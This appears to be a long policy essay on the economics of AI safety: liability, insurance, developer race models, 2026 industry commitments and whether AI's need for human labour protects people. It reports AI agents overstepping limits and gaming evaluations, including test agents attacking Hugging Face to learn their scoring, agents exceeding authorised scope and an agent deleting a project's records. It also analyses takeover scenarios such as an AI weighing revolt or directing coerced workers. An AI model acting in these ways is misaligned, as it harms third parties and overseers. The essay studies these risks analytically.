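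Better AI can weaken the case for paying people to review its work, even if review costs the same. A reviewer who finds a mistake in every 50 items is clearly worth paying, but looks like a waste of money once mistakes fall to one in every 5,000. A firm that drops the reviewer may save more than ordinary mistakes would cost it, but it also loses the last person who might have noticed a rare and very harmful one.

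### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July.

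METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored. Debjani Ghosh, a fellow at NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute, blamed the rewards. Asianet Newsable's *AI safety* quotes her as saying that the models did what OpenAI had trained them to do, which was to "win the eval by any path that worked." Holmström and Milgrom's result would predict similar behavior, because the test rewarded a score and respecting other people's computers did not raise it. Although rewards explain why agents might behave this way, they don't explain why OpenAI failed to stop them.

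The newsletter's September essay says that control methods developers already knew about would have prevented the attack. Anyone who thinks that profit leads to caution has to explain why OpenAI did not use them. Perhaps the company expected to lose more from slower research than from an accident. Or perhaps it made a mistake, and the precautions would have been in its own interest. The second explanation is no more reassuring, because commercial incentives protect the public only if companies act on them competently.

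OpenAI did slow some of its work in response. It paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks, as Axios reported in August, and did not start its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. On 3 September it began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. Its revenue rose by nearly 50 percent in the quarter of the attack, according to an unnamed source. Revenue might have grown faster without the attack, but customers did not leave in large numbers. They had little reason to leave, because the agents had harmed another company during a test and had not damaged anything the customers had bought.

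On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot without permission. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Either way, the pause was much broader than the one in August, and OpenAI needed it because its earlier changes had not solved the problem.

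OpenAI was not alone. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists Google's announcement on 18 September that its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May. An incident can't hurt a company's reputation until people learn of it, which in this case took four months.

In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor find some encouragement in these events. The agents did little serious harm and hid their tracks badly, so the public learned about the danger early and reacted fiercely. They leave open whether this reaction will change how companies behave. The pauses show that a developer will give up some progress under enough pressure, but the pressure came from publicity after the attack, and the publicity depended on the agents being easy to catch.

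### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September, according to Reuters, that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this decision. Customers who let an agent into their computers need to know that it will do only what it has permission to do, because an agent that does more could directly damage their business.

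OpenAI therefore neglected basic precautions when the likely victims were strangers, and held back a product when the likely victims were its own customers. This fits the incentive argument well, but by late September OpenAI had also been under public criticism for two months, and it might have released the same model in June. It is unclear from these two decisions how much customers influenced OpenAI and how much the scandal did.

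The delay was also short. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI #195* that by the time of Anthropic's stock-market listing in November, OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Anthropic's newest model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI therefore gave up about a month of whatever extra sales GPT-6.1 would have brought in, which is weak evidence of whether it would give up a year's lead over its rivals. A developer that decides not to sell a model may also still use it internally.

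More useful agents may also be harder to control. The Hindustan Times opinion column *Preventing a Jurassic Park moment for AI* argues that AI that operates computers and carries out transactions can earn developers far more than AI that only answers questions, but is also much more dangerous. Customers will pay for an agent that stays within its permissions, but also for one with wider permissions.

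### What liability and insurance could repair

At present the user often bears the losses from an AI system's mistakes. The Indian Express' *AI’s real danger is not the future* reports that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, issued a faulty command while deleting temporary files for a heritage project in Bengaluru. The project lost about 15 percent of its records, including photographs of temples and inscriptions, and the society that runs it is now spending 1.5 million rupees on better backups. Although the customer could easily see this failure, the cost did not shift to the developer.

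Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter calls for laws that make AI companies clearly liable for what their agents do. This would help most when developers use agents internally, because a victim such as Hugging Face could bring a claim without being a customer. *A Well Traveled Path Forward for AI Products* suggests asking whether a company could have foreseen the harm and reasonably prevented it, and whether the victim can show that the company's failure contributed to it. Victims would find that contribution difficult to show when the developer holds nearly all the records. Lawmakers could require developers to keep and share those records, or make developers pay whether or not they were careless.

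Compulsory insurance would also help with quality that buyers can't see. An insurer has the money and expertise to test a system more thoroughly than most customers can, and it could inspect how developers use their systems internally as well as the products they sell. But an insurer that based premiums on a fixed set of safety tests would reward developers for passing those tests, which is the problem Holmström and Milgrom described. Basing premiums on accidents would avoid this, but an insurer can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe from accident records that don't contain one.

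Neither remedy can fully deal with harm that costs more than the firm is worth. In the earlier example, the developer would buy the $10 billion safeguard only if it and its insurers together stood to lose at least $20 trillion, since 0.05 percent of $20 trillion is $10 billion. An insurer would go bankrupt long before paying that much, so it has no more reason than the developer to worry about the rest of the loss. If a government promised to cover the rest, taxpayers would carry the risk. Nuclear power in the United States works partly this way. Operators must carry insurance and contribute to a common fund, but the law limits the total they have to pay.

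Courts could get closer to the right incentive by charging more for smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger. Suppose the weakness behind the 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe also creates a 10 percent chance of a minor accident each year. A penalty of $500 billion per minor accident would then charge the developer an average of $50 billion a year, which equals the expected harm from catastrophe. If the safeguard halves both risks, it saves the developer an average of $25 billion a year in penalties, so the developer buys it. The company is worth $1 trillion, so it could pay the penalty.

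A court would have to be very confident to impose a $500 billion penalty for an accident that did little damage, and it would need a good estimate of a catastrophe that had never happened. The method also fails if no smaller accident comes before the catastrophe. After a permanent loss of control, there might be no working court to award damages and no use for the money, so any protection has to apply before the harm occurs. California has asked experts how to verify that developers can shut down an advanced model. An inspector could check for this ability, and an insurer could require it, while the model is still under control.

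## Competition among AI developers

A safeguard that is worth its cost when a developer faces little competition can seem too expensive when a rival is about to release a better model. But competition can also make a developer more careful, as Waymo's lead over Cruise suggests. Which effect is stronger depends on whether safety and performance are complements or substitutes for the developer.

Safety and performance are complements when customers have little use for one without the other. If an agent sometimes deletes its users' files, making it better at mathematics adds little to its value, so the developer has to fix the fault first. They are substitutes when a developer can give up safety for performance without losing customers. If a developer spends three months checking a finished model for signs of deception, a rival can use that time to sell a better product, and buyers may not notice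 any difference in a model that passed the check.

The table gives invented profits for one of two firms in each kind of market.

| Market | Firm's choice | Earns if its rival is careful | Earns if its rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed wins customers | Care | 10 | 4 |
| | Haste | 14 | 7 |
| Customers punish unreliable products | Care | 10 | 12 |
| | Haste | 8 | 5 |

When speed wins customers, each firm earns more by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and earn 7 each. They would each earn 10 if both were careful, but either could then earn 14 by rushing. Firms need no agreement or regulator to be careful when customers punish unreliable products, because each then earns more by taking care, whatever its rival does.

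The second market fits failures that customers notice and can trace, such as wrong invoices or an agent that exceeds its permissions. Exceeding permissions is the fault that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. The first market fits dangers that customers don't see or don't suffer, such as agents that a developer uses internally, AI help with building a weapon, or harm larger than the firm could pay for.

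In the first market, a penalty of 5 for haste would make care more profitable. A hasty firm would earn 9 instead of 14 against a careful rival and 2 instead of 7 against a hasty one, which in both cases is less than it would earn by being careful.

Fear of a shared disaster can produce a third situation. Suppose a hasty firm earns only 9 against a careful rival, because it might destroy its own business too, while the other payoffs in the first market stay the same. Each firm then prefers to match its rival, whether the rival is careful or hasty. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find this pattern when the danger is high relative to the profit from going further. They quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable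 agreement would be very hard to reach.

### What the race models assume and find

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has an ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' "enmity" e runs from 0, when they don't mind who wins, to 1, when they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

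If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each chooses

s = μ / (e × n), or complete safety if the result is 1 or more.

A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by 1/μ points, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also raises the risk of disaster by one point in the one in n races it would have won anyway. The formula gives the safety level at which this gain and loss are equal.

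The table applies their formulas with μ at 4, so that ability can matter up to four times as much as cutting corners, and with e at 1.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more information both raise the risk in this model. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble. When all abilities are public, the leader gives up just enough safety to discourage the runner-up from trying to overtake. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers the 45 percent figure in the last row to about 27 percent.

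Both patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own ability and μ is 10, the risk is 1.3 percent with two teams but 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others. When ability and enmity both matter little, making everyone's ability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. The model leaves out customers, and each team chooses its safety level only once.

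Robert Trager and four co-authors studied what happens when AI becomes easier to make safe. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains their model, in which a developer can get more performance by accepting more risk. A breakthrough in safety research makes a system of given performance safer, but it also makes a more powerful system less risky to build, and a developer may use the whole improvement to get ahead of its rivals. This is called risk compensation, and it resembles driving faster because the car has better brakes. It stops when developers reach a limit beyond which more performance is too expensive, and further safety research then reduces the danger. A small breakthrough may therefore help most when developers were already taking all the risk they could.

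Gan (2026) gives an illustrative numerical example of risk compensation in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three developers race over the same period as in his model of a safety delay, again with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut this chance to 63 percent if the developers kept the same pace, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent.

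In Gan's model, developers race harder when there are more of them. With two developers, each devotes 11 percent of its compute to capabilities research, and the risk is 53 percent. With three, each devotes 50 percent and the risk is 75 percent. With four, each devotes 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the risk is 81 percent. Each developer counts only its own share of the danger it adds, and more rivals means more companies to take customers from. Gan chose the strength of competition so that three developers would use half their compute for research. His figures therefore illustrate how racing could work, but they are not evidence of how much real developers race.

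A firm may even join a race that it expects to leave it worse off than if there were no race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that this happens once the market has enough firms. Suppose a firm that stays out faces a 20 percent chance that its rivals cause a disaster costing it 100. If it enters, the chance of disaster rises to 22 percent, but it gains a 10 percent chance of a prize worth 100. It loses 20 on average by staying out and only 12 by racing, so it races.

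In the same model, limiting developers' resources can backfire. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the model's three economists work, says that when there are few firms, extra resources may go partly to safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) similarly finds that the effect of cheaper compute depends on whether safety or performance improves faster as spending grows.

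These models mostly give similar results about rivals but different results about information. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms race if the danger is low, but slow down without a government's help if it is high enough. Secrecy makes slowing down harder, because a firm that hides its best model can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams could not respond to each other. Knowing a rival's ability may therefore encourage a gamble, while seeing that the rival has slowed down makes it safer to do the same.

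Whether firms race also depends on how much they trust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that firms race until disaster if each thinks its rival is probably a fanatic who will never stop. With moderate trust, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because each firm waits to see the other stop. Firms also have to agree about the danger, because a firm that thinks it is low will race even against a rival it trusts.

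Models of AI races usually assume that developers are purely calculating. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested human players and found that those who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often. The players were not running companies, but the result suggests that a small gap between developers can lead the one behind to take dangerous risks.

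### Whether many rivals keep one another in check

Hanson thinks close competition among developers would make advanced AI less dangerous. He accepts that an AI far better than all others at military and security coding could upset the balance of power, but he thinks this would be much less of a problem if many firms sold similar ability to most customers. A company under attack could then buy the same skill for its defence, so close substitutes would limit a leading developer's power as well as its prices.

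He applies similar reasoning to the AI systems themselves. In *What are reasonable AI fears*, he grants that a coalition of AIs could seize people's property and that most people might then die. But he argues that such a revolt is hard to organise, and that its leaders would have to fear becoming the targets of the next one. He expects law and the threat of punishment to restrain AIs, as they restrain people who care little for others.

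This protection depends on the systems being different enough to fail separately. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of a dangerous flaw.

| Systems in use | Chance that at least one is flawed | Chance that all are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Five with independent flaws | 41% | 0.001% |
| Five with the same flaw | 10% | 10% |

Hanson's argument depends on sound AI systems holding flawed ones back. If flaws arise independently in five systems, some of the systems will almost certainly be sound, but if all five share the same flaw, no sound system remains to restrain the others. More developers can also increase the danger of misuse, because an attacker needs only one system with weak safeguards.

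Some AI systems from different developers share flaws. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) describes how researchers used the published weights of Meta's Llama to devise attacks that also got past the safeguards of three closed systems, ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. The same paper says that a few developers would be easier to monitor than many, and that a responsible monopoly would be better than breakneck competition. But a monopoly would have no rival to check it if it stopped being responsible.

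Similar systems might also find it easier to cooperate. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They all came from one developer's test, so the attack doesn't show that rival companies' systems would cooperate.

Close substitutes could also end the race if every developer published each discovery immediately. Nobody could get ahead, so in Gan's model developers would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. In practice they would publish late, keep some research private and share the rest with foreign rivals. Full publication would also help anyone who wanted to misuse AI, a danger the model leaves out.

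### The commitments of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This fits a market where speed wins customers, since a firm would lose far fewer of them by pausing when nobody can overtake it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a republished news article, Amodei says that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may therefore seldom have the lead that its policy requires for a pause.

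In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI proposed one possible tool in November, when it published how the perplexity of its models had improved and suggested using this to track the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It would be a poor measure of progress on its own, because developers also improve models after training them to predict text and could keep their best results secret.

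Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among developers on the pace of progress, and international cooperation, and committed Anthropic to the first of these. The four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to accept evaluators, but none of these statements committed a company to a specific pace. Outside evaluation is still a useful first step, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can restrain each other only if they can see what the others are doing.

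Development did not visibly slow that autumn either. METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and OpenAI and Google released new models that month. OpenAI did pause some work in September because its agents had misbehaved, not because its rivals had agreed to pause too.

The White House accord of 29 September did not limit speed either. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire outside auditors and give an independent board committee oversight. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed on 3 December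 to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. They also promised minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have the board committees meet by then.

Better controls could reduce danger without slowing developers down. In Gan's model, requiring every developer to devote a quarter of its compute to safety, instead of a twentieth, lowers the risk from 75 to 54 percent, even though developers race harder. The same safety effort under a common limit on research would reduce it to 4 percent. He does not model how well the accord's audits would work, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results.

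Anthropic then slowed part of its own work. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company is moving dozens of engineers and more than 100 other employees to security and related work. The company may extend the delay, but it is continuing smaller experiments. Anthropic also waits 14 days before letting any new model that advances the frontier help build its successors, according to Freedom Bunker, and Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

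This is the clearest case so far of a leading developer accepting a delay without an incident forcing it to, but the delay was small. Even if all of Anthropic's progress had stopped for six weeks, the company would still have made almost 1.8 years' worth of progress in a year at twice the old pace.

If one developer slows down, its rivals may not fully follow. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues expect that when one firm credibly commits to slowing down, the others will slow down too. In Gan's model, they do so only partly. When one of three developers cuts its research to the level that would be best for all three, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction that would come from binding all three.

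Within hours of Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits for everyone on how much smarter than people AI could become, rather than a delay by OpenAI alone. Amodei also says that only a law can ensure wide compliance. Such calls may be sincere even from companies that keep racing, because where speed wins customers, each firm would gain from a rule that bound both firms but lose by following it alone.

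### Whether developers may agree to slow down

Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, and an agreement to deliver better models later could look similar. The common pace in Gan's model maximises the developers' joint profit, so a cartel would choose the same pace. His model has no prices, so it cannot show whether customers would gain from the slower pace.

American antitrust law may permit some agreements between competitors. Gan cites Department of Justice guidance that applies a "rule of reason" to certain joint research and standard-setting, under which a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. He thinks his results support treating safety standards and limits on research differently from agreements on price or output, though they don't prove that an exemption would be harmless. He notes that even the accord's regular meetings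 to set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

The officials who enforce competition law may also be suspicious of such an agreement. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned companies against using safety to lobby for rules that protect them from competitors, according to Baker Botts. A limit set by Congress would largely avoid the legal problem, because companies obeying a law are not conspiring, but it would not bind developers in China. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so American developers could lose their lead in a longer delay unless China accepted a limit too.

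## Whether AI's need for human labour protects people

Another argument for optimism is that people would be fairly safe even with less control over AI, because AI would still need their work. On this view, people who supply something useful would earn a living, have some bargaining power, and give AI systems a reason to leave them alive. But people could have some of these protections without the others. A worker can earn a wage without any bargaining power, and an AI system could need human work without leaving the workers free.

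### Comparative advantage and the wage ceiling

A producer has a comparative advantage in whatever it gives up least to make, even if it is worse than others at making everything. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith describes an investor who hires a secretary even though he types faster, because his own time earns more when he spends it on deals. Smith argues that people could keep well-paid jobs in the same way, even if AI became better than them at every task. AI needs computing power, which is limited at any time, so it would make sense to use that power where it produces the most value and leave other work to people, who don't need it.

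Suppose an hour of compute can produce either 100 analyses or 20 care visits, and an hour of a person's time can produce one of either. AI is better at both, but it gives up five analyses for each visit, while a person gives up only one, so people specialise in visits.

Comparative advantage determines which work people do, but the price of compute limits what they earn. If a compute-hour costs $2, AI can provide a visit for 10 cents, so nobody will pay a person more than that. Analyses sell for 2 cents each, so a person who can't get more than that for a visit can produce an analysis instead. The hourly wage therefore lies between 2 and 10 cents.

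| Price of a compute-hour | Visits AI can provide in that hour | Most a person can earn in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 20 | $0.10 |
| $2 | 40 | $0.05 |
| $60 | 20 | $3 |
| $600 | 20 | $30 |

Scarce compute raises the ceiling on what people can charge for their work, while cheaper compute and better algorithms lower it. In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute can do $1,000 worth of medical work or $2,000 worth of engineering, and a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. He concludes that AI should do the engineering and leave the appointment to the doctor. The AI's medical work is worth five of her appointments, so if the compute costs $2,000, she could charge up to $400 per appointment before AI undercut her. If the price of the compute fell to $500, she could charge only $100.

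Smith responds to this objection by arguing that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI. He expects the value of AI's alternative uses to rise "without limit". But rising demand would push that value up without limit only if it outpaced supply, and firms build more compute when its price is high.

A wage of 10 cents would not necessarily mean poverty, because AI would also make many things cheap. In the example, an hour's pay at the ceiling still buys one visit, as it did before AI, but now buys five analyses instead of one. The danger comes from goods that AI doesn't make cheaper. Smith points out that horses became unaffordable because they took up city land and human attention that could earn more elsewhere. If data centre operators outbid farmers and households for land and energy, 10 cents might buy very little food. He therefore favours some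 legal limit on how much land and energy data centres can use. He also thinks the market might not reach that point, because chip factories are so expensive and hard to build that they could limit AI long before energy does.

### What happens when machines can do all essential work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work, given enough compute, and compute keeps growing. It divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science, is essential to growth. Unless there is more of it, either output stops growing or the work becomes ever more valuable. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, which Restrepo suggests might include hospitality, crafts and academic economics.

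In his model, AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose AI designed buildings and people wired them. As compute grew, designs would multiply but the number of electricians would not grow, so the price of wiring would rise until it was profitable to use compute for wiring too. Until then, the shortage would raise electricians' wages.

This doesn't contradict David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, though it may seem to. Restrepo notes that the theory, which explains trade between countries, never required both sides to specialise. A country much larger than its trading partner can make both goods and set their relative prices, as AI does in the example when it provides some of the visits.

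Once AI does all the bottleneck work, a person's wage can't exceed the value of the compute needed to replace them. Labour's share of income then cannot exceed

human work, measured in compute ÷ (human work, measured in compute + all other compute).

Restrepo illustrates the sizes with estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and all of today's computers together perform about 10²¹. At the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of today's computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would match the capacity of those brains in about 16 years, or 23 at the higher figure. Labour's share could then be at most half, and less than seven years later it could be at most 1 percent. These dates are only illustrative, since AI may need much more or less compute than a brain to do the same job.

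Workers' share of income can shrink without their pay falling. Restrepo shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI, because otherwise some of them could leave and produce what they used to in a zone without AI. But they would need land and energy, which they might not be able to afford if AI made them expensive. Some workers could also lose a lot even if the group gained. In the model, when a new algorithm suddenly automates the last task that requires a skill, the wages of workers with that skill drop at once to the cost of the compute that can replace them.

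The model supports Smith only in part. In its basic version, the price of compute, measured in goods, settles at a fixed level, so wages stop growing. When AI also does scientific research, Restrepo's equations imply that wages keep rising as technology makes each unit of compute more productive. Even then, wages rise more slowly than total output, and the model assumes that algorithms have stopped reducing the compute needed for each task.

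Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, asks what would change if machines could never do some essential physical work. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between physical and cognitive work is exactly one, labour keeps a fixed share of income, set by the weight of physical work in production. If σ is below one, labour's share would approach 100 percent as cognitive work became abundant. But if compute grows without limit, machines would eventually take over even physical tasks that are very expensive to automate. People would therefore keep a share only if some essential task was impossible to automate or if compute stopped growing. Impossibility is a strong assumption, because human bodies already do this work with a modest amount of energy.

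### Whether customers will keep paying for people

Brian Albrecht argues in Economic Forces that human work will last because, as AI makes things cheaper, customers will choose to spend some of the money they save on things that involve human work. Suppose goods and services produced entirely by AI account for 85 percent of spending, and the other 15 percent goes to things such as elder care and live performance, where human work accounts for at least 30 percent of the price. Workers would then receive at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 percent, of all spending.

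Labour now receives about two thirds of income, so the economy would have to grow about fifteenfold before 4.5 percent of it equalled what workers earn today. Albrecht presents the figure as a lower bound given his assumptions and doesn't claim it would be a good outcome.

He has some evidence that demand for human work will last. American consumers have moved much of their spending from goods to services since 1929, and he cites research that attributes more than three quarters of such shifts to rising incomes. In an experiment he describes, people valued human-made art 44 percent more when others could not have it, but AI-made art only 21 percent more.

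Philip Trammell objects that AI would keep inventing new things to buy, and Albrecht takes this objection seriously. Original Coca-Cola once had half the soda market, but its share fell below a fifth as other drinks appeared, even though many people still liked it. The historical evidence also comes from a time when people who wanted more care or teaching usually had to hire a person, so it can't show how many would still hire one if a machine did the job better.

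Even a strong preference for human company would protect workers only while people had the money to pay for it. An AI system spending its own money would have no obvious reason to prefer a human musician.

Wages are also a poor measure of workers' power. The title of Restrepo's paper refers to what would happen if half of all people stopped working. Today the economy would collapse, but in his model it would be barely affected. Workers could be richer than they are now and still gain nothing by threatening to strike.

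### How long AI will need people

For now, AI can't keep running without people. An AI system that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity, because people run the power plants. AI Impacts adds that the processors AI runs on last only about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created.

Cotra calls AI that no longer needs human labour "self-sufficient". In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems with enough chips, factories, power plants and robots to keep making more copies of themselves if every human suddenly died. A misaligned AI with the goal of surviving would have to reach this point before killing everyone. In January 2026, she wrote that this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

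In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee of the publication Understanding AI and Cotra debate when AI will stop needing humans. Lee thinks it will take much longer than Cotra does.

Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10 percent, and his median guess is 50 years.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks today's robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, so better AI could make them useful quickly. Lee doubts that their hands are good enough and expects the cost of repairs to be a lasting problem. Six years ago he thought delivery robots would soon be on pavements everywhere. The robots worked well and their maker has grown, but they are still not everywhere.

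Lee also thinks much of the knowledge that keeps chip factories running exists only in the heads of their staff. He says that if all those people vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with every machine and textbook intact. Cotra replies that firms have good reason to train AI on this knowledge while the experts are still there, and that a capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

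Even very capable robots would take time to build. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of which couldn't do much useful work. If demand surged at the end of 2027 because robots had become able to do most manual jobs, they think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. The main constraints would be factories and the precision gears in the robots' joints.

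Cotra guesses that AI currently depends on the work of tens of millions of people. Replacing 30 million workers one for one with robots, at 7.5 million robots a year, would take four years. It could take less time if robots helped build more robots, a possibility Denain and Rivière leave out.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates how fast an economy could grow if machines built more machines and no human workers were needed, a scenario Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar have also written about. Binder used American government data on what 402 industries buy from one another and found that physical output could double about every year, even with 2017 production methods. Growth would be slower at first because electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time.

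Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers who had lost other jobs could move to that task, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. If production doubled every year, that would take a little over four years. People would keep some bargaining power during that time, but firms would have more money and more reason each year to automate the last tasks.

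AI's dependence on human labour also protects fewer people than it seems to. Thirty million workers are less than half a percent of humanity. An AI system that needed them would also need the farmers, doctors and others who support them, but not all eight billion people.

### Coercion, deception and trade

An AI system that needs human work doesn't have to pay for it fairly. Slaveholders in the American South depended on the people they enslaved, which gave them a reason to keep those people enslaved and working. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. Lee thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace the people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

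How well AI's need for human labour protects people depends partly on how many people it needs. Lee thinks AI would still need far more than a few thousand, because the jobs that are hard to automate are scattered across the world's mines, forests and cable networks. It would be hard to control so many people by force, and skilled workers can do a job badly without their supervisor noticing. Cotra worries that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, coerced people or willing helpers would be enough. Some might not know they were working for an AI if their instructions and pay came through an ordinary company.

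Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that they would gain more from trade than from conflict. Suppose an AI system would gain 100 by seizing control and lose 20 if it tried and failed. If it can't own anything, peace is worth nothing to it, so it gains on average from any attempt with more than a one-in-six chance of success. Rights to trade raise that threshold by an amount that depends on what people have to offer.

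| The AI system's position | Value of peace to it | Chance of success above which it gains by revolting |
|---|---|---|
| It has no rights | 0 | 17% |
| It has rights, and people supply much of what it needs | 40 | 50% |
| It has rights, but people supply little of what it needs | 4 | 20% |

In this example, rights help most while AI still needs people and isn't strong enough to be confident of winning a conflict with them. Rights can't deter a system that is almost certain to win. The AI would also have to trust people to respect its property. It could use its earnings to improve its chances in a later conflict.

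Hanson gives a different argument for freeing AI systems in *What are reasonable AI fears*. He argues that keeping them as slaves could give them a reason to revolt, and that freeing them would cost people little, because AI systems are easy to copy and competition between them would keep their wages close to the cost of running them. But if he is right about wages, most AI systems would earn little from peaceful trade, so Salib and Goldstein's proposal would give them less reason to stay peaceful.

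Comparative advantage explains why two parties gain from trade when neither can take what the other has, but not why a much stronger party would trade rather than take. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, mention a common comparison between people living alongside advanced AI and ants living alongside people. A builder who wants the land under an anthill doesn't pay the ants for it, even if, as some people argue, ants might have something useful to exchange. AI systems might still respect people's property because they feared punishment or had come to value people, but then people would be protected by those motives rather than by the value of their work.

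### Losing influence without a revolt

People could also lose control without any AI system breaking the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people, and that replacing people with AI would weaken this incentive. *The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) raises a similar concern about governments. Its title refers to the "resource curse", in which a state funded by oil has less reason to look after its citizens.

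Binder warns that full automation could turn every state into a petrostate. Suppose taxes on wages provide 60 percent of a government's revenue. If half of all workers went on strike, the government would lose 30 percent of its revenue and would probably have to negotiate. If those taxes provided only 3 percent, the same strike would cost it 1.5 percent. Binder adds that a government with automated weapons would need fewer soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders.

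This can happen without anyone in particular making a bad decision. A firm replaces its managers because its rivals have done so, and a ministry uses AI to draft its rules because the drafts are better. Hanson also expects that AI systems managing other people's property, like human managers, will keep some of the benefits for themselves when the owners can't follow what they are doing. He says that research on this problem gives no reason to think it gets worse as the manager becomes more intelligent than the owner. But that research is about human managers, who are much closer to the owners in intelligence than such an AI would be.

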